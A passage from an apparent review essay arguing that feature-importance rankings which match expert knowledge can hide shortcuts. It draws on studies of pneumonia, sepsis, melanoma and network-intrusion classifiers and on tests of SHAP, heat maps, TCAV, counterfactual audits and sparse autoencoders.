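Treatment can change a feature's importance score. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 pneumonia patients have asthma. With ordinary care, 15 per cent of them would die, compared with 10 per cent of the other patients. Doctors know this and give every patient with asthma intensive care, which lowers their risk of death to 5 per cent. The table shows the SHAP values of asthma for a classifier that uses only this feature.

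| Care for patients with asthma | Deaths with asthma | Deaths without asthma | SHAP value with asthma | SHAP value without asthma | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 150 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | +0.045 | −0.005 | 0.009 |
| Intensive | 50 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | −0.045 | +0.005 | 0.009 |

Asthma would rank the same in both cases because the ranking ignores the sign. A lung specialist who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous would see that the ranking matches this knowledge. But if the hospital used the predictions to choose patients for ordinary care, it would choose those with asthma, and 150 of them would die instead of 50.

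Test accuracy does not reveal the effect of treatment, because the patients in the test data received the same care as those in the training data, and the classifier correctly predicts who dies under that care. Treatment can also hide a risk factor completely. If intensive care had lowered the risk of patients with asthma only to 10 per cent, asthma would have scored zero. Liu and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the low rank of immunodeficiency in childhood pneumonia.

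Adding intensive care as a feature would not help in this example, because all the patients with asthma received it and no other patients did. If some patients with asthma had received ordinary care, researchers could compare the two groups, but doctors might have chosen ordinary care for the milder cases. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend stating that a prediction applies under the care patients received, and using a causal or comparative study to find out what changing the treatment would do.

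### Whether imitating experts is a way of learning from them

A defender of the original argument can reply that medical students also learn by imitation. On this view, if a classifier's ranking matches the experts' because the data contain their judgements, the classifier has still acquired some of their knowledge.

Learning the expert judgement in the data is right when the task is to reproduce the experts' label. A program that labels electrocardiograms as cardiologists would is useful because it imitates them, and a classifier that reproduces the autism score on new questionnaires has learned the scoring rule. In the asthma example, a classifier trained on the doctors' decisions would even have given better advice than one trained on deaths, because only the first would send patients with asthma to intensive care.

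However, a label that follows a medical definition may differ from what experts would decide. Many classifiers for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, learn from labels based on a formal definition called Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a study in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition, so a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would still be late by their standards.

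A model that copies traces of doctors' judgement can still predict outcomes well enough for some purposes. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under current care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that such models could also help catch errors. If a model based on a doctor's orders predicts a low risk and one based on the patient's scan predicts a high risk, either the doctor or the scan model may have missed something, and somebody should check.

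The reply fails when a classifier is supposed to act before the expert does. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system for hospitals. Yang and colleagues report that the model's AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first evidence that doctors were planning treatment. Warnings after that point would have added little to what the doctors already suspected.

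The updated version did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in four US health systems. They fell only to 0.80 to 0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The drop in AUC is only a rough measure of how much a model depends on doctors' judgement, because such cut-offs also change which patients and time periods count, and doctors may have suspected sepsis before they ordered anything. But a list of features would have been a worse guide. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the updated model's inputs include medicines and procedures, which would have suggested that it depends heavily on what doctors have already done.

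## Shortcuts that a ranking may not reveal

Experts' features can fill the top of a ranking even when a shortcut decides many of the predictions. The shortcut may not correspond to any feature in the ranking, may be part of a feature that experts approve of, or may affect too few cases to rank high. This casts doubt on the argument's sixth premise, that the ranking would have exposed a shortcut such as the text classifier's reliance on words from message headers.

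### Ink on the skin

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma-recognition neural network approved in Europe as a medical device. The network had been trained on more than 120,000 images of skin growths. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without marks from a violet surgical pen. They also cropped the images to remove the ink. Specificity is the share of benign moles that the network classified as benign.

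| Images | Melanomas detected, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 benign moles | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% |

The moles were the same in all three sets, so the ink caused the extra false alarms. The researchers suspect that ink was more common in the training images of melanomas, presumably because doctors mark the moles they intend to remove. Cropping also eliminated most of the false alarms that had occurred without ink. Something else around the moles may have misled the network, or the network may do better when the mole fills more of the image.

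A ranking of the properties that dermatologists name, such as colour or an irregular border, would not include ink. Gradient maps did link the ink to the false alarms, but the researchers had drawn the marks themselves and knew where to look. A dermatologist who checked maps only for unmarked moles could not have seen the problem, because those images contain no ink.

### Ports and timing in network traffic

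*Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, reports that the most important features in a public dataset of attacks were connection duration (about 0.28), packet length (0.24) and destination port (0.18). A port is a number that directs traffic to a particular program on the receiving computer. The paper concludes that packet length and port reflect "known attack characteristics", since attackers trying to guess passwords, for example, concentrate on ports 22, 3389 and 445.

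Ports can also be a shortcut. To reduce this risk, *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories. Port categories still took the top five places by average SHAP value, with 83 per cent of the total importance in a decision tree and 73 per cent in a small neural network. The tree's top feature was the absence of a destination port. Attack traffic lacked a destination port in 40.5 per cent of cases in one dataset but in only 0.42 and 0.09 per cent in two others, so a detector that depends on this feature will be of little use on those networks. A security analyst who saw only "destination port" at the top of the ranking might well have approved, because it took a comparison of datasets to show that the feature was unreliable.

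Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, re-examined nine published models for network tasks, all with nearly perfect reported scores. They trained a small decision tree to imitate each model and inspected the tree. They concluded that none of the nine could be trusted outside its original data, and traced every failure to the way researchers had collected, generated, represented or used the training data. They chose the papers informally, so their result does not show how common such failures are across the field.

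One of the nine was a random forest, from a paper with more than 4,000 citations, that detected Heartbleed attacks. The attacker sends a server a short message but claims that it is long, and the server pads its reply with data from its own memory. An expert would therefore look for unusually large replies. The imitation tree likewise picked out the attacks by the size of the server's largest packet.

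In the recorded attacks, however, the attacker had also left the connection open between messages, which made the total time between the server's packets very long. The team generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each leak. The replies were about as large as before, yet the forest detected none of the attacks. It must have depended on something besides the size of the reply, most likely the timing. Experts accept duration as a feature, but here its values reflected how somebody had staged the attacks. The forest's perfect score for Heartbleed came from as few as three test cases.

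### Shortcuts that affect few cases

A shortcut can rank low even when it is a separate feature, because the ranking averages each feature's importance over the whole dataset. Suppose that 2 per cent of patients come from one hospital, and that a classifier adds 0.50 to the predicted risk of anyone with that hospital's code. The SHAP value of the code is 0.49 for these patients and −0.01 for everyone else, so its mean absolute value is about 0.02. If age, blood pressure and three other medical features each average 0.05, the code ranks below all five. But if that hospital adopted the classifier, the code would raise the predicted risk of every patient there by 0.50. A plot of the individual SHAP values would show a small group of extreme points for the code, but a reader would have to look as far as the sixth feature to see them.

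### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Much of the confidence that explanations reveal shortcuts comes from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Of the graduate students who were shown its predictions, all of whom had taken a course in machine learning, more than a third trusted the classifier at first, but substantially fewer did after seeing the LIME explanations. But snow is easy to see and name, and almost half the students had mentioned it before they saw any explanation.

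Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the user does not know what to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. To make the networks rely on a shortcut, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For example, they put the tag only on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

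The researchers then checked whether each network really relied on the shortcut. They took images without it that the network had assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and counted how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x + s) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here *f(x)* is the predicted class of image *x*, *s* is the shortcut and *j* is its class. If 90 of 100 images switch, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every shortcut and every class.

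They tested four ways of making heat maps: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which ignores negative signals on the way back through the network. To compare two maps, they used an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

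- For a known shortcut, they used images that contain it and compared the spurious network's map with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. High similarity means that the map reveals the shortcut.
- For an unknown shortcut, they used images without it and compared the maps of the spurious and normal networks. High similarity means that a user would notice nothing wrong.
- For false alarms, they used images with the shortcut and again compared the two networks. High similarity means that a user might suspect the normal network too.

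The table gives the average similarity for the bone-age networks.

| Method | Tag, known | Tag, unknown | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known | Blur, unknown | Blur, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

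The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, and results for the stripes were similar. The maps did not reveal the blur even in images that contained it; their similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks. However, the paper's appendix lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in the bone-age networks, under an unexplained label, so the size of this failure is somewhat uncertain.

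A bright tag on a heat map did not prove that the network relied on the tag. The researchers also compared the normal networks' maps with the ideal map for the tag and found similarities of 0.41 to 0.81, even though these networks ignored the tag. For the dog photographs, the normal networks' gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more (0.76) than the spurious networks' did (0.71).

The results for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no sign of the shortcut when it was absent from the image. But the two networks' maps had similarity values of 0.35 to 0.39, which count as only weakly similar on their scale. The maps of two normal networks might differ just as much, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The imagined engineer also has only one network, so can't compare its maps with those of a normal one.

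### Expert concepts that looked normal

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. For bone age, the concepts were the parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. This is close to comparing a feature ranking with an expert's list.

When the researchers included the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected that the network relied on it, but it did not detect the blur. TCAV can test for a shortcut only if the user thinks of it first. When the researchers looked only at the radiologist's concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of spurious and normal networks. Such a test can miss small differences, but a radiologist who approved of the normal network's scores would have had little reason to object to the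 spurious network's.

The third kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on the network's error for one test image. If the test image has a tag, more of the top-ranked training images also have one when the network relies on tags than when it does not. Here too, the user has to choose a tagged image and notice what the results have in common. The paper gives similar advice for heat maps. To confirm a visible shortcut, the user should choose an image that contains it and explain the class associated with it.

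### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

To find out whether explanations help people in practice, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts, but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

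| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV led participants to reject the spurious network, with a median of 2, and only when they had been warned. In the unwarned group, all three explanations still lowered the median for the spurious network from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. SmoothGrad and TCAV did this without lowering the median for the normal network, so the doubt they raised was useful. Influential training images lowered both medians, which suggests that they made people more doubtful in general.

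### A program that can read the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity measures reveal little about how much information a map contains. They built ideal heat maps, which highlight the shortcut wherever they should, and useless ones made of pure noise. The ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise maps 0.996 on the measure for unknown shortcuts, so a user could not have relied on it to tell the best possible method from a worthless one.

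They instead train a second classifier, a detector, to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious or a normal network. The detector's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50 per cent means that it found no usable information. For each shortcut, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

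| Image set and shortcut | Heat maps (Integrated Gradients) | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, small square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise on every pixel | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, small square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise on every pixel | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

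Every score was better than guessing. On the 3dshapes images, the network's use of a shortcut could be detected from the heat maps at least 98 per cent of the time, even when the image had no shortcut and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in those maps that a person might use to detect it.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person with one network and no warning would notice a problem. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations contain any information that a program could learn to use. They trained their detector on explanations from 140 networks whose status was known, and tested it on the same shortcut. A hospital could train such a detector only for a shortcut it had already thought of. The detector may also have picked up some other side effect of the altered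 training data. But the result shows that an explanation may contain a trace of a shortcut that people fail to notice.

### Starting from the data

Some recent work looks for shortcuts in the data first, rather than waiting for an explanation to look odd. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, defines a candidate as an attribute *a* whose presence changes the probability of a label *y* in the training data:

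$$P(Y = y \mid A = a) \neq P(Y = y)$$

A classifier may use only some of these candidates, so the second step is to test causally which ones it uses. A published ranking mixes the two steps, leaving the reader to work out from one list both what the classifier uses and whether it should. The formula can't be used to tell whether it should either, because a legitimate sign such as a fever also changes the probability of an infection. Somebody who knows the subject has to decide which associations are spurious.

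*Bias in the Shadows* (2026), which looks for possible shortcuts in network traffic, reviews several other approaches. One removes coarse or fine detail from images, one band at a time, and measures how the classifier's performance changes. This test might reveal that a classifier relies on a blurred background, a shortcut that heat maps tend to miss.

*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), which presents a system for collecting network data, describes a search for shortcuts in rounds. In the first round, the models seemed to rely on a packet's time-to-live value, a counter that limits how many devices the packet can pass through. When the researchers removed this shortcut, the models relied on another. After removing that one too, the researchers found no other obvious shortcuts. LIME and SHAP agreed with the imitation trees in each round, so importance scores can reveal shortcuts that are separate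 features. The paper calls such evidence "necessary but not sufficient" for deciding that a model has learned a shortcut. The results for blur suggest that it isn't necessary either, since a network can depend on a shortcut that its heat maps do not show.

### How data scientists read SHAP plots

Even when a ranking contains a sign of a shortcut, somebody has to notice it and take it seriously. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed 23 data scientists as they used SHAP to explore data on the Titanic's passengers. The researchers classified 12 as experts and 11 as novices, based on a test of AI knowledge and an interview. Participants thought aloud, answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, and afterwards explained how much they had relied on SHAP.

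Novices treated the SHAP plots as the truth about the data. One called the plots more accurate than their own intuition, and many made up stories to explain what they saw, such as that first-class passengers had better access to lifeboats. Another novice wrongly recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and then found that a single prediction fitted this pattern. A third correctly read from the plots that women were much more likely to survive.

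Experts began with hypotheses and used SHAP mainly to check them. One described looking at the explanations and trying "to justify it against my intuition". Many stopped consulting some of the plots once they felt they understood enough, and they often dismissed results or wrote their own code instead. They distrusted the simple bar charts of importance rankings, which novices preferred, and wanted detailed plots from which they could draw their own conclusions.

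This caution did not always help the experts find faults. Some of the plots suggested that the model had overfitted to unusual passengers. Several experts blamed SHAP for this and took it as another reason to ignore the tool. Only two saw that the problem was in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped reveal it. An expert who reacts the same way to an odd feature in a ranking could dismiss the only visible sign of a shortcut.

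Novices answered 80.9 per cent of the questions correctly and experts 74.2 per cent. With so few participants and such varied scores, the difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups were about equally confident, at roughly 6 on a 7-point scale. The study didn't plant a shortcut, so it can't show how often either group would miss one. Its experts specialised in data science rather than in the subject of the data.

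If a shortcut is part of a feature that everybody expects, such as the destination port, novices are likely to accept the feature because SHAP ranks it high, and experts because it fits their hypothesis. Naqvi and colleagues suggest having novices and experts record their interpretations separately before comparing them. This could bring out disagreements about an odd feature, but it would not help with one that both groups expected.

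## Tests that can show more than a ranking

A stronger test than a ranking is to change one property of a case, keep the rest the same, and see whether the classifier's output changes. The melanoma study that drew ink around moles did this for one suspected shortcut, and test sets that isolate a single legal condition do it for one part of a rule. Researchers have since extended the approach to properties they can't draw on the skin, such as an irregular pattern of pigment. These tests can also be wrong, so some researchers also run them on classifiers for which they already know the correct result.

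### Redrawn photographs of moles

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tested five classifiers on telling melanomas from harmless growths that look similar. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) came from smartphone apps, and DeepDerm and ModelDerm were academic models. The researchers built the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, to resemble the winner of a 2020 competition.

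For each classifier, they trained a generative model, a neural network that produces images, to redraw a photograph so that the classifier's output changed. Researchers call the results counterfactual images. If *f* is the classifier and *G(x, c)* is photograph *x* redrawn for the output *c*, training pushed the generator towards two conditions:

$$f(G(x,c)) \approx c, \qquad G\bigl(G(x,c),\, f(x)\bigr) \approx x$$

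The condition on the left means that the classifier gives the redrawn image the requested output. The one on the right means that redrawing the image again for the original output roughly restores the original photograph, so the generator can't substitute a different mole.

Another network was trained to distinguish redrawn images from real ones, which forced the generator to keep them realistic. In an earlier version of the method, this network compared each redrawn image only with photographs that the classifier had given the same output. If photographs of melanomas often included a ruler, the generator could learn to add rulers even for a classifier that ignored them. DeGrave and colleagues compared the redrawn images with all the real photographs, which removed the pressure to make such changes.

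The generator produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each image. Two dermatologists compared the versions without knowing which was which or which classifier was involved. They said which version looked more like a melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had judged 100 pairs, the researchers turned the descriptions into a list of attributes to make the task faster, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. The analysis used 92 ordinary photographs and 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. With five classifiers, this gave 960 pairs.

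| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the growth | More malignant for all five, except ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Yes |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermatoscope images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | More malignant for some, most clearly SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
| Grooves in the surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an established sign |
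| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign for some, more malignant for others | Not an established sign |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign on dermatoscope images, sometimes more malignant on ordinary photographs | Not an established sign |

Darker pigment was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. A comparison with an expert list would therefore have shown a match at the top for nearly all the classifiers. That match would have been genuine, but the same classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The dermatologists could find these attributes because they were free to describe anything they saw, while an expert list contains only what experts consider relevant. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the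 researchers, suggests that hair could become a misleading sign if the melanomas in a classifier's training images happened to be on hairy skin.

Agreement with the dermatologists also did not reliably indicate accuracy. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which version looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at recognising melanomas. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a set of images not used in their training.

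DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding directly by computationally shifting only the colour of 20,260 dermatoscope images. Making the images pinker made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the redrawn images had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. The researchers could not check most of the other attributes this way, because no existing technique could reliably add a pigment network, for example, without changing anything else.

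The redrawn images often differ in several ways at once, so some causes can't be separated. In ordinary photographs, for example, the malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, so the classifiers could be responding to skin tone, poor lighting or both. How often dermatologists noticed a difference is also only a rough measure of its importance, because a change that is hard to see can have a large effect on the output.

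### Concepts as directions inside a classifier

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a test finds the right answer when the answer is known. The image generator takes seven numerical settings, one for each concept on a checklist that dermatologists use to score moles. The concepts include pigment network, vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation, a blue-whitish veil and regression structures (scar-like areas where part of the growth has disappeared). Experts had not labelled the generator's training images for these concepts, so a separate model estimated the labels.

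To test a classifier, the researchers raised one setting from 0 to 1 while keeping the other six settings and the generator's random starting noise the same. They then measured the change in the classifier's logit, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a predicted melanoma probability *p*. A logit increase of 3 raises a probability of 10 per cent to about 69 per cent. They repeated this from four starting points: typical settings for benign moles and for melanomas, both taken from real images, and an artificial prototype of each. The main analysis used the four settings that each raised their own concept more than any other setting did: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and scar-like areas.

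The researchers compared this audit with concept activation vectors, which represent a concept as a direction in a classifier's internal activity. The calculation has three steps:

1. Pass images that show the concept, and random images, through the classifier. Record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers for each image.
2. Train a simple linear model to separate the two groups. Its weights form the concept activation vector *v*, which points from the activity typical of random images towards the activity typical of the concept.
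3. For each test image *x*, calculate the gradient *g(x)*, which states how the output would respond to a small change in each of the recorded numbers. If the product *g(x)·v* is positive, a small step in the direction of the concept raises the output.

The TCAV score, mentioned earlier in connection with the bone-age networks, is the share of images for which the product is positive:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images with } g(x)\cdot v > 0}{\text{number of images}}$$

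Suppose the layer has only two units, *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one image is (3, −1). The dot product is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so a step towards the concept raises the output for this image. If the dot product is positive for 120 of 166 images, the score is 0.72.

The direction depends on the example images. If moles with a veil also tend to have visible blood vessels, the direction for "veil" will partly represent blood vessels, and a classifier that responds only to vessels may get a high score for veil.

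### Controls that failed because concepts occur together

Researchers train a control classifier to detect one concept, so they know what an audit of it should find. Rahman and colleagues first made two controls by dividing images according to the estimated strength of a concept. The veil control had to distinguish the quarter of training images with the highest estimates from the quarter with the lowest. Before running the audit, the researchers wrote into their code that it would count as valid only if, for each control, the setting for its concept had the largest positive and statistically significant effect from at least three of the four starting points.

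The pigmentation control passed from all four, but the veil control failed from each of them, so the audit was not valid by the researchers' own rule.

The control was at least partly at fault. Very few images showed a veil (only 41 of 33,126 had an estimate of 0.5 or more), so the two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in the veil estimate. They differed by 1.22 in blood vessels and by 1.12, in the opposite direction, in pigment network. A network trained to separate these groups would learn mostly about vessels and pigment. The audit's results were close to this, with effects of 4.9 for both the vessel and pigmentation settings and 1.2 for veil. However, the veil setting was one of the three that had not worked well, so the audit might have failed to detect the veil even with a sound control.

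The concept activation vectors passed the same veil control. The images used to define "veil" came from the same estimates as the control's labels, so both contained the same mixture of concepts. The other method had failed this flawed control even though its description was more accurate.

### Matched controls

The researchers then built controls in which only one concept differed. They paired each image with a high estimate for that concept with a low-estimate image that had the same diagnosis and similar estimates for the other six concepts. The paired groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the chosen concept and by at most 0.158 in any other. The researchers trained four controls for each of the four usable concepts, and these differed in random seed or type of network.

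The audit identified the right concept in all 16 matched controls. But the same model had estimated the concepts for these controls and supplied the generator's settings, so its errors could have produced the agreement. The researchers therefore repeated the test with labels from a second model. They could not test scar-like areas, which yielded only 37 training pairs, below their minimum of 50. The audit passed all 12 controls for the other three concepts.

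| Method | Matched controls, first labels | Matched controls, second labels | Correlation between results for different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with redrawn images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.88 |
| Concept activation vectors | 11 of 16 | Not tested | 0.32 |
| Linear model fitted to real images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 0.98 |

Identifying 11 of the 16 controls is far better than guessing, since picking one of the seven concepts at random would identify about two. The vectors failed for all four controls built on one type of network, a vision transformer, and for one other. Rahman and colleagues attribute part of the weak performance to the last layers of the other networks, where the gradient is the same for every image, so each run can only score 0 or 1, but this can't explain the four failures with the transformer. Rahman and colleagues tested only two versions of the method, and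 the standard software version recovered none of the three matched controls they tried.

The audit includes fewer independent tests than the table suggests. The four controls for each concept share the same image pairs, so the researchers count concepts rather than controls. The audit passed for four concepts with one set of labels and for three with the other. The two sets of labels are not fully independent either, because the models that produced them learned from the same expert-labelled images.

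A method can pass such controls and still conflict with another method on real classifiers. The method in the last row of the table fits a linear model that predicts a classifier's output on real, unaltered images from the estimated concepts and the average colour. It passed every test, although its result with the second labels is circular because the same estimates defined those labels. But when the researchers applied this method and the audit to six real melanoma classifiers, the results conflicted. The linear model gave blood vessels the largest weight for all six and gave scar-like areas a negative weight. In the audit, pigmentation had the largest average effect (2.77), followed by scar-like areas (2.17), while blood vessels had almost none (0.29).

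Both methods could pass the controls and still disagree because matching removes most of the correlation between the concepts, and that correlation misleads a linear model. Melanoma classifiers learn from images in which the concepts occur together, so they are harder for the methods to analyze than the controls.

### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

A test should also find little or no effect in a classifier that has not learned the relevant knowledge. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on melanoma labels that they had shuffled among the images, so that it could not learn what a melanoma looks like. Its largest effect in the audit was 0.091, about 2 per cent of the median of 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. The effect was small at least partly because the shuffled-label classifier gave nearly the same output for every image. After the researchers divided each classifier's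 effects by the spread of its outputs on real images, the shuffled-label classifier's largest effect was 47 per cent of the median for the melanoma classifiers.

They therefore trained 17 more. Across all 18, the audit's significance test showed a positive effect in 13 per cent of cases. Under the rule for matched controls, four would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a detector of pigment networks. Eleven of the 18 responded more to pigmentation than to any other setting.

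These results were not just bad luck, because the significance test checks only whether one classifier responds consistently to the generated images. A network that has learned nothing about melanoma may still respond slightly to a darker mole, and a slight but consistent response over 64 series of images is statistically significant. Neither a significant effect nor first place among the concepts therefore shows that a classifier has learned something about melanoma. A published ranking is even weaker evidence, because it usually comes without a significance test and some concept always ranks first.

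The size of the effect, relative to the spread of outputs, was more informative. For pigmentation it averaged 1.01 in the six melanoma classifiers and 0.23 in the shuffled-label ones, whose 95th percentile was 0.88. For scar-like areas, the melanoma classifiers averaged 0.78 and the 95th percentile was 0.43. Even these comparisons are imprecise. If a melanoma classifier beats all *R* shuffled-label classifiers, the probability that chance alone would put it first is

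$$\frac{1}{R+1}$$

With 18, this is 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent, so no result could have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The researchers also trained melanoma classifiers with new random seeds and on a different collection of images. Pigmentation raised the output in all 15 classifiers trained on the original collection and in all six trained on the new one. Scar-like areas had a clear effect in only one of the six classifiers trained on the new collection. Retraining therefore supported the finding about pigmentation but weakened the one about scar-like areas.

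The finding only partly matches the checklist dermatologists use, which counts an atypical pigment network and atypical blood vessels as major signs but irregular pigmentation as a minor one. The classifiers responded most to irregular pigmentation. Rahman and colleagues do not call this a fault, because no dermatologist had checked whether the generated images showed the atypical forms the checklist describes.

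### Settings that change several concepts

Changing one feature at a time is hard. The pigmentation setting raised the estimated veil by 7.2 standard deviations but pigmentation itself by only 3.2. An effect in the audit is therefore the classifier's response to everything the setting changed.

The researchers tried to separate these influences afterwards with a statistical model. They attributed between 3 and 18 per cent of the pigmentation effect to the veil, and larger parts to pigmentation and overall colour. More visible blood vessels raised the output by 0.40 to 1.25, but the setting that made them more visible also weakened other concepts, which lowered the output by 0.12 to 0.77. The classifiers apparently do respond to blood vessels, but these opposing effects had largely hidden that response in the audit. However, the statistical model accounted for only 10 to 29 per cent of the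 variation in output, so the classifiers may also respond to properties that nobody measured.

The generated images are only 128 by 128 pixels, and the melanoma classifiers separated generated melanomas from generated benign moles poorly, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.68, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 on real images. The researchers designed the matched controls only after the first audit had failed, although they fixed each new rule before testing it.

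We know what task each control network was trained on, but even perfect results on the controls would not show how it performs that task. A network trained to detect blood vessels might instead detect redness, and it would still pass if the generator adds redness whenever it adds vessels.

### Rankings of features inside a text classifier

Another response to the problems of input rankings is to rank a model's internal features. These may correspond more closely to concepts an expert would name than single words or pixels do, since a single word or pixel often means little. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) did this for a language model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology.

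A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to reproduce a model's internal activity using only a few active units at a time. In this study, the chosen layer of the classifier produced 768 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder had 6,144 units, of which only eight could be active for any token. Ideally, this limit makes each unit specialise in one recognisable concept. Some units did, such as one that responded to sports statistics and another that responded to discussion of hostages.

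Kerrigan and colleagues rank these internal features by how the classifier labels the articles that activate them. For the class "sports", the score is

$$\frac{\text{articles that activate the feature and that the classifier labels sports}}{\text{articles that activate the feature}}$$

If 500 articles activate a feature and the classifier labels 480 of them "sports", the score is 0.96. The user can also rank features by a particular mistake, such as science articles that the classifier labels "business".

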